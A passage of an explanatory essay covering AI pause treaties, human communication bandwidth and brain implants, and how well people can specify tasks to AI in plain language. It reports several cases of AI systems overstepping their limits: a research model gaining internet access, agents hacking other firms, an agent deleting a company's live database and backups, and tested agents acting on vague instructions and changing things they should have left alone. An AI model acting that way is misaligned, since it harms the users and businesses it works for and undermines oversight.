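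Enforcement looks weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the council's only members at first, and a surprise inspection would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have intelligence agencies watching the other. But the uses of force that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, such as the 2025 air strikes on Iran, were against countries without nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous, and a threat to do so would be less believable.

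The draft is also out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of November 2026 suggests that AI now speeds up research considerably. If that is right, a treaty signed now would also have to control what people do with existing models. That is much harder than inspecting training, because a model that took thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

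In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would rely less on inspectors than earlier plans. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Companies would gradually retire the old chips. Members of the group write in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

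### How quickly a limit would wear out

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁷/3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵, in four years.

The true rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The International AI Safety Report gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3 or 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10 with a method it describes as quite unreliable, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers 10 or more possible. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for matching a level of ability that another model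 has already reached.

The table applies these rates to a system that now needs 10²⁷ operations to train. Training it in one year would take about 32,000 H100s today, running at half their top speed.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed in four years | H100s needed to train it in a year | Years until it needs only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 10 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 400 | 6.3 |
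| 6× | 7.7 × 10²³ | 25 | 3.9 |
| 10× | 10²³ | 3 | 3 |
| 60× | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for about a day | 1.7 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a job that needs about $1 billion worth of chips will need only about $12 million worth four years later. Intelligence agencies could probably find the larger set of chips but might miss the smaller one. At tenfold a year, a few chips in an office would be enough by then. The 60-fold rate probably could not last four years, but even one year of it would badly weaken a treaty.

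This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that if governments controlled only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. A single discovery could also push progress above its average rate. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

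However, a limit on training might itself slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could be due to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes helped large training runs more than small ones. Some of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore come from companies using more computing power every year, which a treaty would stop. This evidence rests partly on extrapolation, but if it is right, a treaty would last longer than the table suggests.

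### Open models and distrust

Some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The UK government's AI institute put the gap in hacking and other cyber tasks at four to seven months, Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove an open model's safeguards.

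A ban on training would cover open models too, since their developers need the same chips. But it would have to begin before anyone trained a dangerous system. A top open model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can recall it after publication. A company that keeps its model private still cannot prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy. At the present pace, a government that waited until a closed model turned out to be dangerous might have about four months before anyone could download something similar.

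Barnett, who also works at MIRI, sorts the threats to a future ban by how easily governments could reverse them. Better training methods and model releases are almost impossible to undo, and the spread of chips is difficult to undo. Most political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. A government that expects to change its mind later may therefore wait too long, and Barnett warns that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance.

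Distrust is a serious obstacle, though one of the reversible ones. Restraint in the stag hunt depends on trust, and inspections are the main way to create it. But armies and intelligence agencies have data centres that they will not want foreigners to enter. An honest country that refused an inspection could look guilty, because it has no other good way to prove that a site is harmless. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties, despite their deep distrust of each other.

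A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not make others comply, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What governments and companies have tried

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within months, but it was not binding. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what such a ban might look like.

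In 2026 the US government showed that it could make a company switch off a leading model. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a reduced version of its Mythos model, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from both, and Anthropic had to disable them, according to the campaigner Andrea Miotti in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The controls were binding, but they restricted who could use the models, not training. By November Epoch AI was testing a successor, Fable 5.2.

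OpenAI has paused some of its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses improved OpenAI's security and delayed its work by a few weeks at most. OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and its rivals had no obligation to join.

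Dario Amodei published an essay in September on how companies and governments could "pace" AI, with outside evaluators inside companies and agreed thresholds of ability. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments that month. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) gives experts' assessments of those commitments. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading companies already set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common standard.

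On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The signers did not commit to slowing down, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, leaves open who chooses the auditors and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

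Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the document has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

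The talks between the United States and China matter most, because a ban depends on both. In November 2024 the two governments agreed not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. After a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The incident channel could become a first step towards inspections, but so far neither country has accepted any limit on training.

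In Congress, a bill from Sanders and Casar would legally ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Common Dreams reports that in November Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to adopt both measures. The ban would stop American companies but not Chinese ones, so without a treaty it might delay superintelligence only by about the length of America's lead over China.

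American voters seem more willing to slow down than their government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in every party and age group chose "too fast". This does not mean that 64% would support a ban, especially one that let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

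### Objections to a ban

Some critics think the danger is overstated. A reply to Miotti in Persuasion argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by helping scientists design vaccines quickly, and that a ban could deprive people of these tools. The draft treaty would exempt existing models and specialised systems, but general language models produced the major mathematical results of 2026, so freezing their development could sacrifice large benefits.

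The same reply argues that self-improvement cannot continue without limit, because almost every real process eventually levels off. This is probably true of AI as well, but, as with Kelly's similar objection, the limit could be far above human ability. The reply also rejects the idea that AI systems will develop goals of their own. Agents from several AI companies hacked into other firms in 2026, which may look like evidence of such goals, but a commentary in ITWeb blames such incidents on people who gave software too much access and too little supervision. It recommends independent testing and penalties for preventable failures, and warns that talk of superintelligence distracts regulators from these measures. A government could adopt them and also restrict training, but its time and attention are limited.

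Other critics accept that there may be a danger but expect a ban to fail. One way it could become unworkable, according to Barnett, is that governments that expect it might stockpile chips first. Research might also move from companies, whose products outsiders can test, to secret military sites. Scher and colleagues admit that a small project using a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Mint replies that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to disguise all of them. That is a good answer for now, but it gets weaker as training becomes cheaper.

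A ban would also give governments new powers to track researchers and monitor computers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede this, but think that a private company controlling superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, are unsure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes preparing for a slowdown without starting one. It recommends developing verification methods now and setting thresholds for risky automation of AI research. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety or wider use of existing AI. This approach has fewer drawbacks than a ban, but it relies on governments noticing the danger in time.

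A pause could increase the danger if computing power kept growing while companies waited. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the total available grew at that rate during a two-year pause, and training methods improved threefold a year, a company could resume with the equivalent of 56 times as much computing power (2.5² × 3²). Progress might then be too fast for safety work to keep up. The hardwired pause avoids much of this by stopping the production of chips that can train models.

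Whether a pause reduces risk can depend on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that can pause once while its computing power keeps growing. During the pause, the company continues to run its current model, which carries some risk. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. By about the thirteenth month, the model in use is more dangerous, so a pause starting then adds as much risk as it removes, and a later one increases the total. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, including that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises faster than that, the rush to catch up after a pause could make even an early one harmful.

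## Is human language too slow a channel?

Elon Musk wants people to use brain implants to keep up with AI, and he is right that speech and typing are slow. But there is little evidence that an implant would let a healthy person communicate much faster. A system that already has a lot of information about its user also needs very little new input to work out what the user wants.

### Musk's case for brain implants

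Musk was calling for a high-bandwidth connection to the brain as early as 2016, according to muskwiki's *Neuralink*. He gave the full argument when Neuralink launched publicly in April 2017, in interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a post by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why. Musk said that AI would far surpass human intelligence and that his warnings about it had clearly had no effect. People put out information extremely slowly, he said, for instance by moving two thumbs over a phone, so an AI system would find them too slow to talk to and would "just go by itself". He argued that the more separate it was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them.

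Unless people merged with AI, they could then expect to live like house cats, which Musk called a good outcome. He thought a fast enough implant would make an AI system feel like part of its user, just as a person's appetites and reasoning both feel like "me". Billions of people would be connected to AI this way and make decisions about the future together. When Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than its user, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve everything, but called it "directionally correct".

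In an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Elon Musk said that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day, while an AI system might communicate at trillions of bits per second. He said that even a friendly system would get bored waiting, and that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for it. He guessed that implants might carry a million bits per second within five years.

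Musk used the tree comparison again in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 每经网 in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). This time he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second, and said any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment, meaning how well an AI system's goals match people's.

### How to count bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million, which is why the game Twenty Questions works. Picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂*N* bits. If some options are more likely than others, the average is lower. With *p*ᵢ for the probability of option *i*, it is

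*H* = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ).

Identifying one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits. If one option has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the average falls to 0.24 bits, because the answer is rarely a surprise.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the typist would produce about 48 bits per second. But a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit per character, so the typist's real rate is about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next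 second (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

A difference counts toward the rate only if it matters to the task. If the typist holds a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91, the text is the same, so the difference is noise. Without this rule the rate would have no definite value, because timing the keys more precisely would always yield more bits.

### The measurements

Zheng and Meister are biologists at the California Institute of Technology. They ran no experiments of their own, but searched a century of laboratory studies, along with competition results and Guinness World Records, for activities whose information rate they could calculate, as Neith describes in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. These are some of the results:

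| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 160 words a minute, 5 bits each | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
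| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance, 4 or 5 glances a second | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings | Two objects out of 1,000 possible ones in half a second | 40 |

Zheng and Meister summarise the rates in the table as "about 10 bits per second". This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the rates differ by a factor of nine. *Brain Computer Symbiosis*, an earlier paper that also treats human communication as a bottleneck, gives a similar range of about 1 to 50 bits per second.

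The usual figure for speech is higher, at 39 bits per second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues obtained it in 2019 from recordings in 17 languages, by multiplying the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second. Languages with more information per syllable tend to be spoken more slowly, which keeps the rates similar. For example, eight syllables per second at 5 bits each gives 40 bits per second, as does five syllables per second at 8 bits each. Zheng and Meister point out that 39 is too high because the method doesn't account for much of the predictability of language. They get 13 bits per second for spoken English by assuming a slow, comfortable pace and using Shannon's estimate, which accounts for more of that predictability.

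The senses take in far more information than people act on. A human eye has 6 million cone cells, which handle daylight vision. Each can transmit about 270 bits per second, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. The eye compresses this signal, and the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that people act on roughly one bit in every 100 million that their senses collect. They consider the reason an unsolved problem.

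Musk's claim of less than one bit per second is about right as a daily average, though he reached it by counting tokens instead of bits. Someone who types 2,000 words a day produces about 10,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per second over the day's 86,400 seconds. To average a full bit per second, a person would have to type or speak about 17,000 words every day. But this average includes sleep, meals and listening, so it mostly reflects how little people choose to say. His later figure of 100 bits per second is the relevant one for how fast people can communicate, and it is higher than the measured rates.

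Musk's figure for machines, a trillion bits per second, is harder to compare with the human figures because it measures the raw capacity of a connection, while they count only the information that matters to a task. A high-quality YouTube video of somebody giving a talk takes about 8 million bits per second, but the words amount to about 13 bits per second. Machines would still be far ahead on any fair count, but the gap would be smaller than in Musk's figures.

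### Would an implant be any faster?

Musk's plan assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". People have only one thought at a time, but because it could be any of about a thousand in a given second, they feel as if they had all of them at once. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and they say he could use a telephone instead.

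Champions who solve the Rubik's cube blindfolded are good evidence for this. They spend about half their time studying the cube and half turning it. Studying it needs very little movement, so if the hands were the bottleneck, it should take much less time than the turning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) similarly distinguishes sending a choice from forming it. More electrodes could make an implant faster and more reliable, but its user might not decide what to say any sooner. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not be able to get around the limit.

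Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", and he and Andrew Pruszynski published the objection in 2025. Angle estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that controlling the body's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. The estimate comes from the implant company Paradromics, which has an interest in a high number, but it is plausible because the body has many joints that move at once. Meister replies that he knows of no case where somebody has learned or responded much faster than expected through unconscious processing.

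Even if Sauerbrei is right about the brain as a whole, his objection does little to support Musk's argument. Someone with an implant might steer a robotic body at hundreds of bits per second, but signals about balance would not specify which disease an AI system should work on first. Giving instructions is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei called the case for a very low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

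No healthy person has yet used an implant fast enough to test the prediction. Perhaps people could learn to use a new channel in ways that current tasks don't reveal. But many of the measurements come from champions and professionals who have practised for years, and even their rates fall within a few multiples of 10 bits per second.

### What implants can do for patients

Brain implants have improved quickly. In 2017 the record for typing with one was 8 words a minute, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*. By 2021 a paralysed patient could produce 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, by imagining writing by hand. In 2023 another implant turned attempted speech into text at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second, which is half the speed of a fast typist. This is a big gain for someone who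 can no longer speak, but a healthy person would gain nothing because speaking is more than twice as fast.

If implant speeds kept rising as they did from 2017 to 2023, almost eightfold in six years, they would reach Musk's million bits per second in the late 2050s, rather than in 2029 as he suggested. They would exceed the fastest rate at which anyone has been shown to make choices long before the late 2050s.

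The implants of 2021 and 2023 still depend on language. They detect the movements a patient is trying to make with a hand or mouth and convert them into letters and words. So far, the fastest way to get a complicated thought out of a brain through an implant is for the patient to put it into words.

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024 and can move a cursor by thinking about it, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials. In 2017 Musk predicted that people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, or by 2027. Neuralink's president now hopes to give an implant to one healthy person by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

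Surgery is a large part of the delay. MIT Technology Review pointed out in 2017 that NeuroPace needed 16 years to get its implant for stopping epileptic seizures approved, and that was for people with a serious illness. Devices that need no surgery carry information much more slowly. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in April 2026, found that people pointed and clicked at about 5 or 6 bits per second with a mouse, but at less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, which reads signals from outside the skull.

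### Why a few words can be enough

A low rate matters only if people have a lot of information to send, and choosing between plans takes little. Suppose a system has drawn up a million equally plausible plans and a person wants one of them. Identifying it takes 20 bits, which at about 5 bits a word is four words, or a second and a half of speech.

More generally, if the listener gives the intended plan a probability *q*, the speaker has to supply log₂(1/*q*) bits:

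| Probability the listener gives the plan | Bits needed | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | under a second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2 | under a second |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 4 | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 100 | 20 | 7.5 seconds |
| 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 200 | 75 seconds |

The number of words needed to pick out a plan grows slowly with the number of plans, because each word can multiply the number of plans a speaker can distinguish by about 32 (2⁵). A minute of ordinary speech is enough to pick one plan out of about 10²⁴¹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even a superhuman system is unlikely to offer anyone more plans than that.

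How many words a person needs therefore depends heavily on how well the listener guesses. Imagine an assistant that can prepare ten kinds of report. Its user wants the usual kind nine times out of ten, and otherwise one of the other nine, with equal chances. If *p*ᵢ is how often the user wants report *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability the assistant gives it, the average number of bits per request is at least

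Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1/*q*ᵢ).

An assistant that knows the user's habits needs only 0.8 bits on average to learn which of ten reports the user wants. The user could say nothing most of the time and speak up only when they want something different. A new assistant that considers all ten reports equally likely needs 3.3 bits. An assistant that is 90% sure that the user wants a report other than their usual one needs 6.4, about eight times as many as the first. Replacing this mistaken assistant with the well-informed one would save as much time as making the user speak eight times faster.

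Real conversation is less efficient than this, since people can't say a fifth of a word. They also leave things out or don't know exactly what they want, but an implant could not transmit a preference its user has not formed.

Engineers already make up for slow channels by having machines predict what the user wants. People who type with an implant can enter the start of a word and let the computer finish it, and a robotic arm can work out the details of a movement once the user has chosen where it should go. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person who wants a drink and says only "sip beer", because the robot has already predicted the likely requests. An AI system could learn much more about its user by reading years of email and documents, which it can take in at computer speed without taking any of the user's time. Many users would object on grounds of privacy, so they may have to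 choose between sharing more of their data and spending more time explaining what they want.

Musk made much the same point in the 2024 interview. He said that a speaker gets tenfold compression by using one word for an idea that would otherwise take ten. He described memes the same way, because they refer to an idea the listener already has. He allowed that compression might be healthy, since it makes people work out what is essential, and he expected people with faster connections to become more long-winded.

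### Would a faster channel make AI safer?

Musk wants speed mainly for safety, and that is the weakest part of his argument. In worrying that an AI system would get bored, he assumes that it loses something by waiting. But a program waiting for one person's reply can do other work in the meantime, as language models do when they serve millions of people at once.

A faster channel would let people give a system more feedback, which could help it learn what they want but would not by itself give it a reason to care. Two rival companies can exchange messages instantly and remain rivals. A faster channel also would not necessarily make people a better match for the system. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya observes that bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, and so take in and put out information at similar rates. They differ from people in how their brains process it,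 so even a perfect implant would not make a bonobo think like a person.

An implant that can write to the brain also creates a new danger. Wait But Why warns that a hacker could use one to change a person's thoughts or vote without their knowledge. A hostile AI system could presumably do the same. If people worry that AI systems will turn on them, a slow channel they can read and switch off has some advantages.

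Slow human output is a handicap in one case, controlling a fast system from moment to moment. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a second and can't predict which answers its user would prefer. The user would have to supply 1,000 bits per second, far more than anyone can. If the system gets 999 in every 1,000 right without help, the corrections take only about 11 bits per second, which is close to what people can manage. But to find the one mistake, the user would have to check all 1,000 decisions each second, which is faster than anyone can read.

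### The channel into the person

People take in information faster than they produce it. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, compared with 10 for typing. Their range for reading may be a little high. They also say that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words a minute, which implies a normal rate of about 230 words a minute, or 19 bits per second. Even at 19 bits per second, reading is faster than listening to a talk, which is 13. Listeners can narrow the gap by speeding up a recording, and Musk says he plays podcasts at up to twice the normal speed. For most people, the quickest way to use an AI system is probably to speak to it and read its replies.

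Pictures can be quicker still for some purposes. A chart can show at a glance a trend that would take a paragraph to describe, and someone choosing a sofa would rather see ten photographs than read ten descriptions. Superhuman AI will surely use images as well as words. But attention also limits how much people can take in from images. When researchers showed people 16 drawings for half a second, most could name two of them, and only one person ever managed three.

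Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to use the eye's full capacity. Several companies put electrodes in blind patients' eyes to send raw signals from a camera. According to Zheng and Meister, all the patients remained legally blind, and the main companies have gone out of business. Zheng and Meister prefer a device that recognises the objects and people in a scene and describes them aloud, which was already practical in 2018. The implants may have failed because their electrodes were too crude, so their failure does not prove that sending raw signals is a mistake. Neuralink is developing another implant, Blindsight, which bypasses the eye and stimulates the visual part of the brain directly. In May 2026 the company expected its first patient by the end of the year.

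When the material is difficult, though, people spend most of their time understanding it. A book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits, which a person can read in three to seven hours at the rates above. Working through an advanced mathematics text of that length may take a year, and doubling the reading speed would save only a few hours. Likewise, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and announced in November 2026 is very long, but reading the words takes far less time than checking the argument.

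Urban and the writer Ramez Naam discussed four levels of access to knowledge that an implant could provide. At the first, a person wonders about a fact and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person knows the fact a moment later. At the third, the person knows it instantly, without noticing whether it came from memory or the internet. At the fourth, the person can download *Moby-Dick* and discuss its themes as if they had read it. Naam thought all four were eventually possible, but that the fourth would take a very long time, if it happened at all.

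## Can people say what they want in ordinary language?

People can usually start a task in ordinary language, but they rarely say everything that matters to the result. They leave things out because they think them obvious, forget them, or haven't decided on them yet. A short request is enough only if the listener guesses the rest correctly.

### What one request leaves out

Edd Baldry, in *Words are hard*, uses the example of booking a flight to argue that typing is often a poor way to deal with machines. Baldry lives about an hour south of Turin and sometimes travels to Bristol. A natural request would be "Book me a flight from Turin to Bristol on Tuesday, coming back on Friday." It leaves at least seven things open:

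| Left unsaid | What Baldry wanted | How a system could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Other airports near Turin | Milan, Genoa, Nice or Lyon would do | Search them all and show what each would save |
| Other airports near Bristol | Heathrow, but not Cardiff, Birmingham or the rest of London | Check past bookings, or ask |
| Time of departure | After taking the children to school | Read the calendar |
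| Time of return | Before school ends | Read the calendar |
| Carbon emissions | Some way to make up for them | Ask |
| Price against convenience | Not stated | Show several flights |
| Whether to pay at once | Not stated | Ask before paying |

Asking people about price in advance may not work. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may change their mind on learning that it leaves at five in the morning. Until they see the options, they may not have decided how much they would pay for an extra three hours in bed.

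Baldry's full version of the request runs to more than 80 words and still leaves things out. It allows seven airports at one end, counting Milan's three, and two at the other. That gives 14 routes out and 14 back, or 196 combinations. The request doesn't mention a car, but if Baldry drives to the airport and leaves the car there, the return flight has to land at the same airport, which leaves only 28 combinations.

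Baldry doubted that a machine could handle such a request. A current language model could follow it easily but might still book a flight home to the wrong airport.

Instructions at work have similar gaps. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with programming agents, which are language models that can take actions such as editing files and running commands. In 56% of the records, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have worked out from the project itself about half of the useful additions people made later.

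### Three older arguments about language and control

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that instructing machines in ordinary language would make people's work harder. He gave two main reasons in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay from the late 1970s. One was that a person and a machine have to communicate as well as divide the work between them, so a badly chosen interface can create more work for both.

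His other reason was that formal notation helps people avoid nonsense. A few simple rules determine whether a step in algebra is legitimate, so schoolchildren can do what once took a genius. In ordinary language, people can easily make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

The instruction "remove the duplicate customers from this list" leaves open whether a J. Smith and a John Smith at the same address are one customer or two. A programmer has to decide this to write the rule in code, but someone who gives the instruction in English may never notice that there is a decision to make.

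Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as difficult to use as to make. Language models have refuted this for many purposes, since people who cannot program now get working software by describing it. But the models produce that software by writing code, so people still depend on formal notation even when they don't write it themselves. Somebody still has to decide about J. Smith, but now the model may do it, and the user may never find out what it chose.

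The main alternative to language is direct manipulation, in which people move objects on a screen instead of describing what they want. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains its appeal in terms of two gaps. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person wants and the commands a system accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge the result. For example, someone who wants to control how fast a water tank fills has to work out the rate in their head if the meter shows only the current level. A dial showing the rate would spare them the arithmetic.

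Language models have greatly narrowed the gulf of execution, the gap between what people want and the commands a system accepts, because people can give instructions in their own terms. They have done less to narrow the gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of telling whether the system did what the user wanted. For example, if a model reports that it removed the duplicates from a customer list, that message doesn't show whether the right customers are left.

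Pointing has limits too. Circling a cluster of dots on a chart is easier than describing where it is, but "every file that nobody has opened for a year" is easier to say than to point at, because it picks out a whole class of files by a rule. Hutchins and colleagues noted that pointing is also poor for repetitive jobs, and they expected programming languages to remain in use alongside it.

Shneiderman and Maes (1997) later debated how much people should do for themselves, in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation", wanted visible controls with predictable effects, so that people would take responsibility for what they did. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 cases of young offenders. An odd line of dots on it turned out to be a group of drug arrests from one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to look for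 everything an eye might notice.

Pattie Maes, who built software agents at MIT, answered that people had too much information and too many tasks to manage everything with sliders. She said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. One of her group's agents sold second-hand CDs. The seller might set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the agent would haggle. This short instruction was enough because the agent had few choices to make and a mistake would cost a few dollars. Maes said she concentrated on tasks where mistakes did little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right.

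Maes insisted that agents and visible controls were complementary, and by the end of their debate Shneiderman mostly agreed. Shneiderman also said that natural-language interaction had "not been a success", since several commercial products based on it had disappeared. That judgement is now out of date. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

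These figures are good evidence that people will use language to deal with computers, but weak evidence that language is the best way to do so. People may use chatbots partly because they are cheap or free and need no training. The totals don't measure how often people got what they wanted, or whether a different interface would have served them better.

The interface may also affect what people expect of a computer. Johnson and Roberts observed in *Direct manipulation* that visible controls encourage people to think of a computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant. People expect a good assistant to know some things without being told.

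### Do agents ask, guess or fail?

In 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that served car-rental businesses. The agent was reportedly working on a test version of the company's system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of what can happen when an instruction doesn't set limits.

One test gave AI agents 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or restarting a service. Each operation had 32 wordings, from exact to very vague, and the agents could act without approval. When the instruction named its target exactly and the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 9%, and in 75% of cases they changed something they should have left alone.

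Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the software connecting it to its tools. The danger of a mistake made almost no difference to whether they acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared system and been impossible to undo. Ji and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models, so the strongest models may be more careful.

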